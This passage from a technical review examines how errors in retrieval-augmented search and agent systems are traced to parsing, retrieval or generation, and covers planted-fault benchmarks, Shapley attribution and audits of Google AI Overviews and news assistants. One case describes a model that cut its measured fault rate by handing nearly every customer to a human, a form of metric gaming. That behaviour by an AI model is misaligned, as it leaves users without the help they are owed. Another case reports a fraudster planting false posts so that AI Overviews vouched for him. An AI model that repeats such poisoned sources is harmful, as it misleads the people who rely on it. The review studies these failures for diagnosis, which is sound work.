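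A rerun must also start from the same conditions as the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each state several times and continued the run from there. The restored copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when the tool failure rate was 5%, and in 20 when it was 20%. The saved states lacked the current position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which tools failed. Restoring that position removed every difference.

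In a document system, the page may have changed since the first run, or the provider may have updated the model. A team that wants to rerun failures needs to save the original page, the index and the model version along with the trace.

### An early experiment with human corrections

The method is older than RAG. Nushi and colleagues cite work from 2011 that replaced a vision system's components with people. In their own captioning experiment, they tested crowdworkers' corrections separately and together on 1,000 images. The table gives the share of captions that workers then judged satisfactory.

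| Corrected component | Satisfactory captions | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | – |
| Detector | 68.0% | 10.2 |
| Language model | 59.3% | 1.5 |
| Ranker | 73.6% | 15.8 |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 |

The three separate gains add up to 27.5 points, close to the 29.1 from correcting everything. So the components interacted little on average, though they interacted strongly on some images. Averages can hide these interactions because corrections that help some images harm others. When workers corrected only the activities in the detector's list, the share of satisfactory captions fell slightly, to 57.1%. The language model sometimes turned the corrected words into nonsensical phrases such as "A woman holding an office".

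The corrections also differed in thoroughness, and a correction shows how much a perfect component would help only if it is as good as that component's output. Workers could remove bad captions from the language model's list but could not write better ones, so the 1.5 points probably understate what a better language model would contribute. The workers standing in for the ranker chose from ten existing captions, and for 19.2% of the images most of them found none that fitted.

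The full set of corrections and judgements cost $1,850. For a document system, the equivalent work would be transcribing pages and marking the right passages, which may need experts.

### When two repairs interact

Fixing a parser and a generator together can improve accuracy much more than fixing them separately. Suppose a system answers 70% of questions correctly, and a team tests it with perfect versions of both.

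| | Real generator | Perfect generator |
|---|---|---|
| Real parser | 70% | 73% |
| Perfect parser | 74% | 85% |

If the team repairs the parser first, that repair adds 4 points and repairing the generator then adds 11. In the opposite order, repairing the generator adds 3 points and repairing the parser adds 12. The total is 15 points either way, but the parser's share is 4 or 12 depending only on the order of repairs.

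The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain, averages a component's contribution over every possible order:

parser = ½ × [(74 − 70) + (85 − 73)] = 8 points

generator = ½ × [(73 − 70) + (85 − 74)] = 7 points

The two repairs gain 4 and 3 points separately, and doing both gains 8 points more than their sum. The Shapley value gives each component its own gain plus half of the extra 8, which produces the same figures as above. This is a reasonable way to divide credit when there is no reason to prefer one order of repairs.

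However, it is not a forecast, because a team that repairs only the parser will gain 4 points, not 8. A team that can make only one repair should compare 4 points with 3 and consider the costs.

The average also can't be used to identify the cause of any particular wrong answer. Even the four accuracy figures are not enough to determine how many answers each repair would fix. Both columns below fit the figures for a test of 100 questions, assuming that no repair spoils a correct answer.

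| What would correct the answer | Possibility A | Possibility B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the parser repair | 4 | 2 |
| Only the generator repair | 3 | 1 |
| Either repair alone | 0 | 2 |
| Both repairs together, but neither alone | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 15 | 15 |

To find out whether an answer needs both repairs or either one would be enough, the team has to compare the four results question by question. Applying the Shapley value to one question doesn't help much, because each component gets half the credit in both cases. The team must make both repairs if the answer needs them, but can choose the easier one if either would be enough.

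*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes the same problem in multi-step agents. Suppose a run fails only if two steps both go wrong. Correcting either one prevents the failure, so testing them separately makes each look fully responsible, and the blame adds up to about 200%. If one step has already been corrected, correcting the other changes nothing, so the other looks irrelevant.

Shah tested the Shapley value on a small artificial example of this kind, where the exact total effect was 0.91. The method assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to the two steps and almost nothing to a third, harmless one. This confirms that the calculation works when the causes are known, but Shah didn't test its accuracy on real agent failures.

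The number of combinations is another obstacle. Two components require four versions of the system, five require 32, and an agent run with 30 steps would require more than a billion. Shah therefore estimates the average from a random sample of orders.

### Faults planted at a known search step

A method for finding causes is hard to evaluate on real failures, because nobody knows the cause for certain. *When Failures Propagate* (Pothuru, Setty and Vidra, 2026) avoids this problem by deliberately introducing faults. Its benchmark, AgenticRAG-FP, was published in August and uses agents that plan their own searches.

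In the main experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered questions that required three searches. The researchers took runs that had ended in a correct answer and spoiled one search step by removing its results, replacing them with irrelevant documents, or adding a false or outdated claim. The agent then continued from that step and chose its own later searches, so it could carry the fault forward or recover from it.

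The agent recovered in more than 80% of cases, leaving 100 failures. The fault was at step 1 in 43 of these, step 2 in 36 and step 3 in 21. Pothuru and colleagues then asked three diagnosers to name the faulty step.

The *coverage rule* checks each search's results for words from the correct final answer and flags the earliest step with too few of them. The *LLM judge* reads the log and flags the earliest step that went wrong. *Frozen-hop repair* reruns one search on clean documents, keeps the other steps unchanged, and has the model answer again. It repairs each step in turn, starting with step 1, and flags the first one whose repair makes the answer correct.

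| Diagnoser | Fault at step 1 | Fault at step 2 | Fault at step 3 | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage rule | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 39 |
| LLM judge | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 29 |
| Frozen-hop repair | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 41 |
| Always name step 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 43 |

The coverage rule's 0.91 looks impressive until one sees that it named step 1 in 96 of the 100 failures. The first of three searches rarely returns the final answer even when it works perfectly, so the rule nearly always finds it lacking. Simply naming step 1 every time would have identified more faults than any of the diagnosers. (That result depends on the mix of failures, and with more faults at step 3 it would look worse.)

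The paper calls the coverage rule "Doctor-RAG", but the zeros come from Pothuru and colleagues' own adaptation of the coverage idea, not from the system of that name. That system's diagnosis model, which Jiao and colleagues trained, judges whether the evidence is sufficient as part of its reasoning about the whole run and does not use a separate coverage score.

A second experiment planted subtler faults by changing one fact in an otherwise relevant document. It used two agents, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, with keyword search. It also added *suffix regeneration*, which repairs one search and then lets the agent redo all the later steps.

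| Diagnoser | Step 1 (91 failures) | Step 2 (51 failures) | Step 3 (35 failures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage rule | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LLM judge | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Frozen-hop repair | 0.88 | 0.59 | Not tested |
| Suffix regeneration | 0.92 | 0.14 | Not tested |

In this experiment, the two repair methods could try only two steps and always started with step 1, so they never reached step 3. At step 2, frozen-hop repair found 30 of the 51 faults and the judge found 25, a difference that could be due to chance.

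Suffix regeneration found only 7 of those 51, probably because of the order in which it tests the steps. It first "repairs" step 1, which was fine, and the agent then redoes step 2 using clean documents. This removes the planted fault, so the answer comes out right and the method blames step 1. Shah also warns that rerunning from an early, harmless step reruns the faulty one. This is less of a problem in a document pipeline, because a faulty parser will normally garble the same table again.

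In one case, the agent had to name the president of the country that had set up a Commission on Truth and Friendship with the birthplace of Satyo Husodo. It originally found Indonesia, then East Timor, then the president, Francisco Guterres. After the researchers changed "East Timor" to "Chris Harrison" in the second set of results, the agent reported that the president's name was not provided. Only frozen-hop repair traced the error to step 2; the coverage rule and suffix regeneration traced it to step 1, and the judge traced it to step 3.

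False facts rarely appeared in the answer. Of 527 runs with a changed fact, 350 still gave the correct answer and 60 repeated some of the planted text. The other 117 went wrong in some other way, as the East Timor run did. This makes it hard to trace a wrong answer back to the fault that caused it.

These results probably overstate how well the diagnosers would perform in use, since all four methods received the correct answer, which a system in use would not have. The samples are also small. The 21 failures at step 3 came from only ten questions, and the 95% interval for frozen-hop repair at that step runs from 0.24 to 0.75. The researchers also did not rerun the agents without a planted fault, so some of the failures may have had other causes.

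### Finding the faulty step in agent logs

Most benchmarks for this task use natural failures and human labels. The best known, Who&When, contains 184 failures. Zhang and colleagues had three annotators judge from the logs which error was decisive, without rerunning anything. The annotators spent 84 hours in total and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The best method in 2025 identified the labelled step in 14.2% of cases.

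Newer models do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. The models named the labelled step in 43% to 52% of the short logs, which average nine steps, and in 25% to 39% of the long ones, which average 29. *VERSE* (2026) reports a similar weakness from its own reruns of coding agents, finding that reading a trace reveals the kind of failure "far more reliably than the failing step".

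More complete logs make it easier to find the step that caused a failure. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 220 failed runs, with everything each agent received as well as what it wrote. Its best log-reading method identified the right step in 17% of cases from the agents' outputs alone and in 30.3% from the full logs. Letting the method rerun steps to check its diagnosis raised this only to 33.3%. The labels may partly explain the small gain. If one agent makes a mistake that another was supposed to catch, the benchmark attributes the failure to the agent that missed it, and a rerun can't show which agent was responsible for catching it.

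A method can also score well because of where the labels fall. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always naming the last step was correct 67% to 96% of the time, without reading the log. In most of the failures they studied, the agent had given up while the task was still possible, and by convention the label went on the point where it stopped. Only 66 of 596 failures, or 11.1%, had a step that reruns could confirm as the one that made success impossible. On those, always naming the last step did little better than chance. Any method for blaming stages needs to be compared with a fixed rule in the same way.

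Some researchers now use a log only to form a suspicion, which they then test. *DoVer* (2025) describes a system that tests a suspected step by changing it and continuing the run. This requires agent software that can save and restore its state, and adding that ability to two existing systems took considerable work.

Canale and Soulis use no labels. A model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action at one step, and the original agent continues from there five times. The model's score is the success rate after the replacement minus the success rate when the agent repeats its original action at the same step. The best of 13 recent models, Grok 4.7, scored 51.3 points and the lowest scored 32.3, although none of the differences between models was statistically reliable. A model can score well with any repair that works, even if it comes after the earliest mistake.

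The benchmark also shows how much can depend on a single step. In one run, an agent paid a customer several refunds for late deliveries but got the final email wrong. Nine models each proposed a new email, and with each one the agent succeeded in four or five of five attempts, compared with one of five with the original email. Another model chose the step just before and changed the amount of the last refund. With that change the agent failed all five attempts, compared with three successes in five when it restarted from the same step with the original refund.

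## Wrong answers in public AI search, judged from outside

Replacing one stage at a time requires access to the system. People who use or audit a public AI search product see only the answer and its links, and can't tell which passages the model received or what the parser did to them. They can still compare the answer with the cited page and with the truth, which sometimes rules out several stages as the source of the error.

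### Comparing the claim, the cited page and the truth

Suppose a public search product gives several false answers about how many Merrow 4s the factory built, and each answer has one link. A user opens the links and looks for the number.

| Answer | What the cited page contains | Possible origin |
|---|---|---|
| 210 | 210, in a text from before production ended | An outdated source, or a poor choice of source |
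| 210 | 225, after a recent update | An old copy of the page in the index, or the model's memory |
| 25 | 225 under Built and 25 under Still flying | Parsing, extraction or generation |
| 140 | Only the Merrow 5, with 140 built | Retrieval, and a model that overlooked the mismatch |
| 300 | No production figure | The model's memory, a page the product didn't cite, or a link attached to the wrong claim |

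In the first row, the product repeated its source faithfully, so parsing and generation probably worked. The same would be true if the page had always been wrong. But the user can't tell whether retrieval failed, because a newer page on the web may be missing from the product's index.

An archived copy of the page could show when 210 changed to 225, but not which version the product had stored. The answer 25 is just as hard to trace, because the product would give the same answer and link whether parsing damaged the table or the model misread it.

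### One claim in nine without support

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) made this kind of comparison on a large scale in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, a study of the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results. From March 13 to April 21, 2026, they sent Google 55,393 searches from Google's own lists of trending topics. Google returned an overview for 7,583 of them (13.7%), but for 64.7% of the searches phrased as questions.

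A program saved each overview and downloaded the pages it cited, typically eight. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, then split the overviews into single factual claims and compared each claim with the text of all the pages its overview cited. This produced 98,020 verdicts.

| Verdict | Share of claims | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| A cited page clearly supports it | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
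| The cited pages support it only loosely | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars would end around 10:30 p.m. |
| No cited page mentions it | 7.0% | AXS sells tickets for Coachella 2026 |
| A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon (it only loops around it) |
| The cited pages disagree | 1.4% | *Good Grief* is a film from 2024 |

The last three groups make up 11.0% of the claims. Only the last group points clearly to the sources. A contradicted claim suggests a parsing or generation fault, unless the page has since changed. A claim that no page mentions could have any of the origins listed for the answer 300.

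Two people checked 100 of the verdicts and agreed with 98. However, they worked from the same reference texts as the model, so they tested its reading of those texts but probably not the audit's own parser, which extracted them from web pages. If that parser dropped a table, a fact in the table would count as unsupported even though any visitor to the page could see it.

Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that their program skipped social media sites such as YouTube and Reddit. Of the claims it marked as unmentioned or contradicted, 5,658 came from overviews that cited at least one of these sites. If the skipped pages supported every one of those claims, the unsupported share would fall from 11.0% to about 6.7% under the audit's definitions. Removing all 5,658 claims would give about 5.3%, but about 1,430 of them contradict another cited page. Support from a skipped page would only move those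 claims to the group where the pages disagree, which still counts as unsupported.

The other fault affected pages that change constantly. In the climate category, which was mostly weather searches, the cited pages supported only 48.2% of claims. The overviews took temperatures and forecasts from Google's weather data, and the program sometimes read the cited pages hours or days later, after the numbers had changed. Checking an answer against a page that has since changed can make a correct answer look false.

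An auditor also cannot rely on repeating the search. When the same search produced an overview on two different days, the text was identical in only 0.06% of cases and the set of links in 0.24%. On average, the two overviews shared 15.7% of their combined distinct links, or about two links if each listed eight. Outsiders therefore have to save the answer and its cited pages immediately.

Google's ordinary search results are also a poor guide to what an overview's search could find. Of the websites that the overviews cited, 29.8% did not appear on the first page of results for the same search. A user who finds the right page in the ordinary results can't conclude that the model received it.

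### Unsupported claims and false claims

Checking whether the cited pages support a claim doesn't show whether the claim is true. The AI company Oumi tested AI Overviews on 1,609 questions from SimpleQA, whose correct answers are known. About 91% of the overviews gave the right answer. Of all overviews, 39% were right and had support from the cited pages for every claim, while 52% were right but contained at least one unsupported claim. The test checked accuracy only for the answer to the question, so the extra unsupported claims may be true or false.

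Support and accuracy can move in opposite directions. According to Search Engine Land, the overviews' accuracy in Oumi's tests rose from 85% to 91% after Google replaced Gemini 2 with Gemini 3. The share of correct answers without full support also rose, from 37% to more than half. An auditor who measured only support would have concluded that the product had become worse. TechSpot reported that Google called the testing flawed because the questions don't resemble real searches.

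Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, sent 3,611 health questions to Google in September. They estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements that had a citation. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. Google's overview included an instruction to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages gave.

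The researchers also had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against criteria written by physicians. Overviews with better-supported statements were no more accurate. One plausible reason is that a model can recall true statements that aren't on the cited page or repeat false ones that are, so a page's support for a statement is weak evidence that the statement is true.

Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of health claims, the highest share of any topic, while Agnoli and colleagues found support for 56.7%. Agnoli and colleagues compared each statement only with the pages cited for it, whereas Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page in the overview. A correct statement with the wrong link would therefore fail the stricter test but pass the other. The questions also differed. Xu and colleagues had only 74 health overviews, all from trending searches, while Agnoli and colleagues used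 questions from realistic conversations, with a median length of 31 words.

The checking software can underestimate how often statements are supported. Agnoli and colleagues used HallOumi, a classifier made by Oumi. It disagreed with human coders on 19 of 100 sampled statements, and in 16 of those 19 the coders had found support that it missed. The researchers corrected their estimate for such errors. If Oumi's own test used the same classifier without a correction, its 52% figure is probably too high.

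### What journalists found

Journalists who know a story can judge whether an answer is true as well as whether its sources support it. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, reports an audit by 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries. In May and June 2025, the broadcasters asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 news questions, and their journalists evaluated 2,709 answers.

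Evaluators judged each answer on five criteria: whether the cited sources support its claims (sourcing), whether its facts and direct quotations are correct (accuracy), whether it separates opinion from fact, whether it adds value judgements to a broadcaster's reporting, and whether it gives a non-expert enough context. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. Sourcing problems were the most common (31%), followed by problems with accuracy (20%) and context (14%).

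The assistants all had significant accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of their answers, but Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers and the others in 15% to 24%. This again suggests that missing support is a poor measure of falsehood. The prompts may have caused some of Gemini's sourcing problems, because they asked the assistants to use a particular broadcaster's sources where possible. Gemini often responded by naming the broadcaster without linking to anything the broadcaster had published.

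These categories describe what is wrong with an answer but don't identify which stage caused the error. The individual cases contain enough detail to narrow that down.

| Assistant's claim | What the cited source contains | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| A bird flu vaccine trial is under way in Oxford (Copilot) | A BBC article from 2006 | Source or its selection |
| Arriving at a left-wing family dinner in a Tesla can provoke hostility (Perplexity) | A satirical column | Source or its selection |
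| Police reopened a murder case after a man's exoneration (ChatGPT) | The new investigation began during his appeal | Parsing or generation |
| A union's members can't withstand "drastic pay reductions" (Perplexity, as a quotation) | "savage pay cuts" | Generation |
| Francis became pope in March 2013 (ChatGPT) | An encyclopedia article about the Finnish broadcaster Yle | Memory, an uncited page or a misplaced link |

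The claim in the last row is true, although its source is irrelevant. The altered quotation is the easiest error to trace. A parser can drop words or run them together, but it doesn't replace them with synonyms, so the model must have changed the union leader's words. Invented links also point to the model, since a retriever can't return a page that never existed. The broadcasters found such links in answers from Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT.

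Another answer from Copilot named Francis as the current pope and also gave the date of his death, citing the same Wikipedia article for both. An old copy of the article may have contributed to the mistake. But comparing the two statements would have exposed the contradiction, so generation was probably a decisive stage, whatever happened earlier.

The error rates are out of date because the assistants' models have changed since the tests. In the BBC's share of the tests, the proportion of answers with significant problems had already fallen from 51% to 37% within about six months.

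### When the source is wrong

Satire and outdated articles are separate causes of wrong answers, although some error taxonomies exclude faults in the corpus. They were prominent in May 2024, when Google had just made AI Overviews available to everyone in the United States and people shared strange answers on social media. Google's explanation of those answers is informative because the company could examine its own system, but outsiders can't verify the explanation.

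Google's *AI Overviews*, a blog post about the errors, says that overviews generally don't hallucinate. When they are wrong, it says, it is usually because the system misinterpreted the question or a nuance of language on a web page, or because the web has little good information on the subject.

One widely shared overview answered the question "How many rocks should I eat?" Almost nobody had asked Google this before, and hardly any website discussed it seriously, a gap Google calls a "data void". However, the website of a geological software company had republished a satirical text on the subject, and the overview linked to that page and repeated it faithfully. Republication probably made the joke harder to recognize, because such a company is a plausible source on rocks. Another overview's advice to stick cheese to pizza with glue came from a discussion forum.

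Google reported that many faked screenshots of answers had been shared, including some about leaving dogs in cars and smoking during pregnancy, and encouraged people to run the searches themselves. Repeating a search is a weak test when overviews change from one search to the next, because a real error may not appear again.

Google announced more than a dozen technical changes and described several of them:

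- Better detection of nonsensical questions that should not get an overview.
- Less use of satire and humour.
- Less use of forum posts and other user-generated content that could offer misleading advice.
- No overviews for some kinds of questions where they had not proved helpful, with extra restrictions for health.

These changes affect which questions get an overview and which pages the system can use. None specifically concerns how the model reads a page, although Google had named misreading as a cause "in a small number of cases". Overviews still drew on user-generated content in 2026. In Xu and colleagues' sample, 14.2% of the links in overviews went to social media, forums and video sites, compared with 49.9% of the links on the first page of ordinary results.

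Social media posts can also contain deliberate lies. *Man Posing As San Francisco 49er Charged* (2026), a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Oregon, describes charges against two men over fake investments. Prosecutors have identified 26 victims and allege that the men took about $1.3 million. One of the men allegedly met women through dating apps and posed as a player for the San Francisco 49ers football team, in person and on social media. Both men are presumed innocent unless convicted.

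The press release doesn't mention AI, but a court document quoted by Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* does. According to the document, when some of the women became suspicious and looked the man up, search engines and AI sometimes described him as a genuine 49ers player because of his false posts. He also reportedly posted a screenshot of an AI Overview that called him a wide receiver for the team.

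Retrieval, parsing and generation may all have worked as designed here, since the overview repeated what the posts claimed. The error came from the posts and from a system that treated them as reliable. Comparing several sources would not have helped if the same man had written them all, which is likely for someone with no real football career. The team's official roster could have exposed the lie, but only if the system had checked it and treated a missing name as evidence. The screenshot made the problem worse because it presented his own claim as independent confirmation from Google.

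In August 2026, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news, tested how AI products handle falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia. They put 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv, which Russia had in fact shelled.

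*AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly corrected the falsehoods, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. The same false stories were online for all the products, so the presence of those stories alone did not determine the answers. The better products may have selected more reliable pages, or their models may have been more likely to flag a false premise, but the answers alone don't show which.

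## How the diagnosis decides which fix is made

Only a search product's developers can repair the cause of its wrong answers, and they use a diagnosis to choose which component to change. If the diagnosis is wrong, they will probably change a component that works and leave the fault in place.

### The usual remedy for each fault

The table combines the fixes that Leung and colleagues recommend for chunking, retrieval, reranking and generation with advice from two practical guides, LlamaIndex's *RAG Failure Mode Checklist* and *An Agile Method for Implementing Retrieval Augmented Generation Tools in Industrial SMEs* (2025). The fixes for parsing and extraction follow from the faults described earlier.

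| Diagnosis | Usual remedy | If the diagnosis is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or outdated source | Add or update documents | The right page was already there, and the retriever still ranks it too low |
| Parsing | Change the parser or OCR software and process the documents again | The new text has the same content, and the answer stays wrong |
| Extraction | Describe the fields better and allow "not stated" | No description can separate cells that the parser joined |
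| Chunking | Cut at sentences or headings, with some overlap | The team rebuilds the index, and the retriever still misses the passage |
| Retrieval | Combine keyword and embedding search, rewrite queries, fetch more passages | The model already had the right passage and now gets more distracting ones |
| Reranking | Train the reranker on similar documents, or pass on more passages | The reranker still can't promote a passage that the retriever never found |
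| Generation | Improve the prompt, use a stronger model, do arithmetic in code | The model still lacks the evidence |

Suppose the parser deleted the Merrow 4's table, which was the only place on the page that showed how many were built. A team that blames the model might add a line to the prompt about reading tables carefully. The model has no table to read, so at best the new line will make it decline to answer.

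If the parser instead misread 225 as 125, fetching more passages will not correct the digit. Another page might give 225, but the model would have to choose between two figures, and the other new passages might distract it. *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that adding one distracting passage to a complete set of evidence lowered performance on two-step questions by more than 26%.

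Some faults call for opposite changes to the same setting, so a team that confuses them will make its problem worse. LlamaIndex suggests retrieving more chunks and reranking them when the right one is missing, but retrieving fewer when the model fails to use the right one among many.

Developers can quickly check whether a fix works by rerunning the failed questions. *RECTIFY* (Murugaraj, Lamsiyah and Theobald, 2026) describes a tool that sorts failures into 23 types, proposes a change of settings for each type, and reruns the affected questions if a developer approves. In a test on 100 questions about fictional companies, keyword search had returned irrelevant chunks in seven cases, and adding a reranker improved all seven answers. In eight others, the retriever had found evidence for only part of the question. Retrieving six chunks instead of three improved five of these answers, left two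 unchanged and made one worse.

The samples are tiny, and one small model, Mistral-7B, both wrote and graded the answers, but the results still show why "retrieval" can be too broad a diagnosis. With keyword search, ten failures were attributed to retrieval, but seven needed a reranker and three needed more chunks.

### Fewer errors, but a larger share for the model

Leung and colleagues used their classifier, RAGEC, to sort 832 wrong answers to the 3,108 English DragonBall questions into four stages. They then made two changes based on this diagnosis and ran all the questions again.

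Most chunking errors came from cuts that separated a fact from its context, so the researchers replaced fixed chunks of 128 tokens with chunks of about the same size that follow sentence boundaries. Most retrieval and reranking errors involved missing passages, so they also retrieved more chunks and passed more of them to the generator. They did not change the generator.

Wrong answers fell from 832 to 534, which raised the share of correct answers from about 73% to 83%.

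| Stage blamed by RAGEC | Errors before | Errors after | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chunking | 239 | 88 | 29% | 16% |
| Retrieval | 262 | 130 | 31% | 24% |
| Reranking | 59 | 28 | 7% | 5% |
| Generation | 272 | 288 | 33% | 54% |
| Total | 832 | 534 | 100% | 100% |

After the changes, the generator's share of the errors rose from 33% to 54%, mostly because errors at the other stages fell by more than half. Generation errors rose by only 16, from 272 to 288, and the generator's share would have reached 53% even if they had not risen at all. Shares are useful for deciding what to work on next, but judging whether a stage has become better or worse requires counts or rates per question.

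The small increase has several possible explanations. The generator now had the evidence for questions that used to fail without it, and it answered some of them wrongly. The extra chunks may have distracted it. RAGEC's rules may also have contributed, because they attribute errors to the generator more readily when more of the needed chunks reach it.

Fabricated content, which is what many people mean by hallucination, accounted for only 34 of the original 832 errors. Preventing all 34 would have helped far less than these two changes, which removed 298 errors. But RAGEC has a separate category for misinterpretations of the retrieved text, which contained another 178 errors that many users would also call hallucinations. After the changes, fabricated content rose to 53 errors and misinterpretations fell to 164.

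The experiment shows that the two changes reduced errors when combined, but not how much each contributed or whether the diagnosis led to a better choice. Leung and colleagues did not test a fix for a wrongly identified stage as a comparison. Since RAGEC had attributed errors to generation most often, the obvious alternative would have been a new prompt or a stronger generator, and nobody knows whether that would have removed more or fewer than 298 errors. Better chunking and more passages are also standard advice, so a developer without any diagnosis might have made the same changes.

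### Four diagnoses and four repairs

Doctor-RAG, which Jiao and colleagues built for agents that search several times, uses the diagnosis to choose a repair for each failed answer. A model reads the failed run, assigns the error one of four types and marks the step where it began. The system keeps the steps before that point so it doesn't repeat them.

| Diagnosis | Repair | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
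| Format error: right answer, wrong wording | Write at least ten versions of the answer | 39.5% |
| Reasoning error: enough evidence, wrong conclusion | Reason again from the faulty step, using the documents already found | 24.1% |
| Retriever error: good query, missing evidence | Reword the failed queries, fetch more documents for each, and answer again | 17.1% |
| Search error: bad query | List which facts are known and which are missing, then search for the missing ones | 13.1% |

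Diagnosing a failure before repairing it worked better than a plain rerun, which discards the failed attempt and starts again. For ReAct, one of three agents tested with the model Qwen3-8B, Doctor-RAG repaired 21.8% of failures and a rerun repaired 12.2%. The gap was smaller for another agent, Search-R1 (19.8% against 16.6%). Doctor-RAG was also faster. It took 308 seconds to diagnose and repair ReAct's failures from one question set, compared with 713 seconds for the reruns.

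Repairs succeeded in 22.1% of cases when the diagnosis was correct and 10.5% when it was wrong. This suggests that a correct diagnosis doubles the chance of a repair, but a failure that is hard to diagnose may also be hard to repair. Jiao and colleagues tested this by taking the 587 misdiagnosed failures, supplying the correct label and repeating the repair. The success rate rose only from 17.2% to 19.8%, or by about 15 cases. (The paper thus gives two success rates for the same misdiagnosed failures, 10.5% in one comparison and 17.2% in the other.)

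One reason for the small gain is that 62% of the wrong diagnoses confused retriever errors with search errors. The repairs for both involve new queries and new documents, so the confusion did little harm. A diagnosis needs to separate two faults only if they need different fixes. The correct label helped more with reasoning errors, where the rate rose from 33.3% to 39.0%.

In a separate test, Jiao and colleagues replaced the four repairs with a generic one. On MuSiQue, the hardest of the three question sets, the gain in exactly correct answers fell from 11.4 to 6.3 percentage points. So choosing a repair by error type seems to help, even though correcting the remaining wrong labels adds little.

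Several features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to a system in use. A diagnosis counted as correct only in the sense that it matched a larger model's label. Doctor-RAG worked only on answers already known to be wrong, and its diagnosis model received the right answer as part of its input. A deployed system would have neither advantage and might damage good answers by trying to repair them. Format repairs counted as successful if any of the ten or more versions matched the expected wording, but a user who needs one answer would gain little from so many versions. These repairs made up about a quarter of all the successful ones.

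### A rule for choosing between fixes

A team with several possible fixes and limited time can compare them with a simple estimate:

value of a fix = (errors attributed to the stage × chance that the attribution is right × share of those errors the fix would cure) ÷ cost

Suppose a team has RAGEC's original results and is considering two fixes, each taking ten days. A better prompt with examples would correct 40% of true generation errors, and a better embedding model would correct 35% of true retrieval errors. These percentages and the ten-day estimates are invented, but the other numbers come from Leung and colleagues' data.

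| | Generator fix | Retriever fix |
|---|---|---|
| Errors attributed to the stage | 272 | 262 |
| Share the fix would cure | 40% | 35% |
| Errors cured per day, if every attribution is right | 10.9 | 9.2 |
| Chance that an attribution is right | 51% | 67% |
| Errors cured per day, allowing for wrong attributions | 5.5 | 6.1 |

Once the team allows for the classifier's mistakes, the retriever fix ranks above the generator fix instead of below it. With these cure rates, the generator fix would rank first only if at least 56% of the generation verdicts were right. Of the 122 verdicts checked, 51% were right, but with a sample that small the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 42% and 60%. On this evidence, the retriever fix is the slightly better choice.

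The estimate also leaves out errors that the classifier assigned to the wrong stage. A better retriever would also help with retrieval errors that RAGEC attributed to the generator. The corrected shares from the human labels imply about 350 retrieval errors and 200 generation errors, so the retriever fix would prevent about 12 errors a day and the generator fix about eight. A team that has checked a sample by hand should therefore use corrected counts for every stage, because discounting each stage's verdicts separately doesn't add back the errors that were wrongly assigned to other stages.

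The share of failures that a fix would correct is usually the least reliable number in the estimate. Trying the fix on 30 or 40 failures gives a rough value, but the trial should also include questions that the system already answers correctly, because the fix may make some of those answers wrong. These new errors should be subtracted from the number corrected. Murugaraj and colleagues rerun only the affected cases, so their test would miss any new errors among the other questions.

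A fix can lower the error rate by making the system less useful. *CARE*, which retrains a customer-service model on its own failures, compared several ways of training it. One version had confirmed faults in 1.88% of conversations, slightly fewer than the deployed version's 1.97%. It did this by handing customers to a human in the first turn, and it passed only 15.1% of simulated cases, compared with 94.1% for the deployed version.

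When weighing a fix, developers should count slower answers and higher running expenses as well as their own time. When a fix requires almost nothing, such as one more line in a prompt, trying it is often less work than estimating its value.

### Why the model gets the blame

Users see the model's answer but seldom what the parser or retriever supplied. In interviews for *RAGTrace* (2025), a tool for inspecting RAG systems, six of seven domain experts did not clearly understand how such systems retrieve knowledge. Users who don't know that a search took place can hardly report that it failed, so they will tend to complain that the model is unreliable.

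Developers see more, but they can also have trouble separating the stages. *RAG Without the Lag* (2025) presents a debugging tool and a study of how 12 engineers used it. It describes retrieval and generation as so intertwined that developers struggle to tell which one caused an error.

Troubleshooting advice can also direct attention away from the parser. None of the 13 items in LlamaIndex's checklist covers parsing, although the company sells a parser. Its first step is to print the retrieved chunks and check whether they contain the answer. If they do, the checklist points to the amount of text in the prompt or to the model.

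A developer investigating the Merrow's 22525 would find no separate 225 in the chunk and turn to the items on chunking, embeddings and search, none of which would restore the table. If the chunk contained 125 instead, the developer would probably assume that retrieval had worked and start changing the prompt. In both cases, comparing the chunk with the original page would reveal the error in a minute.

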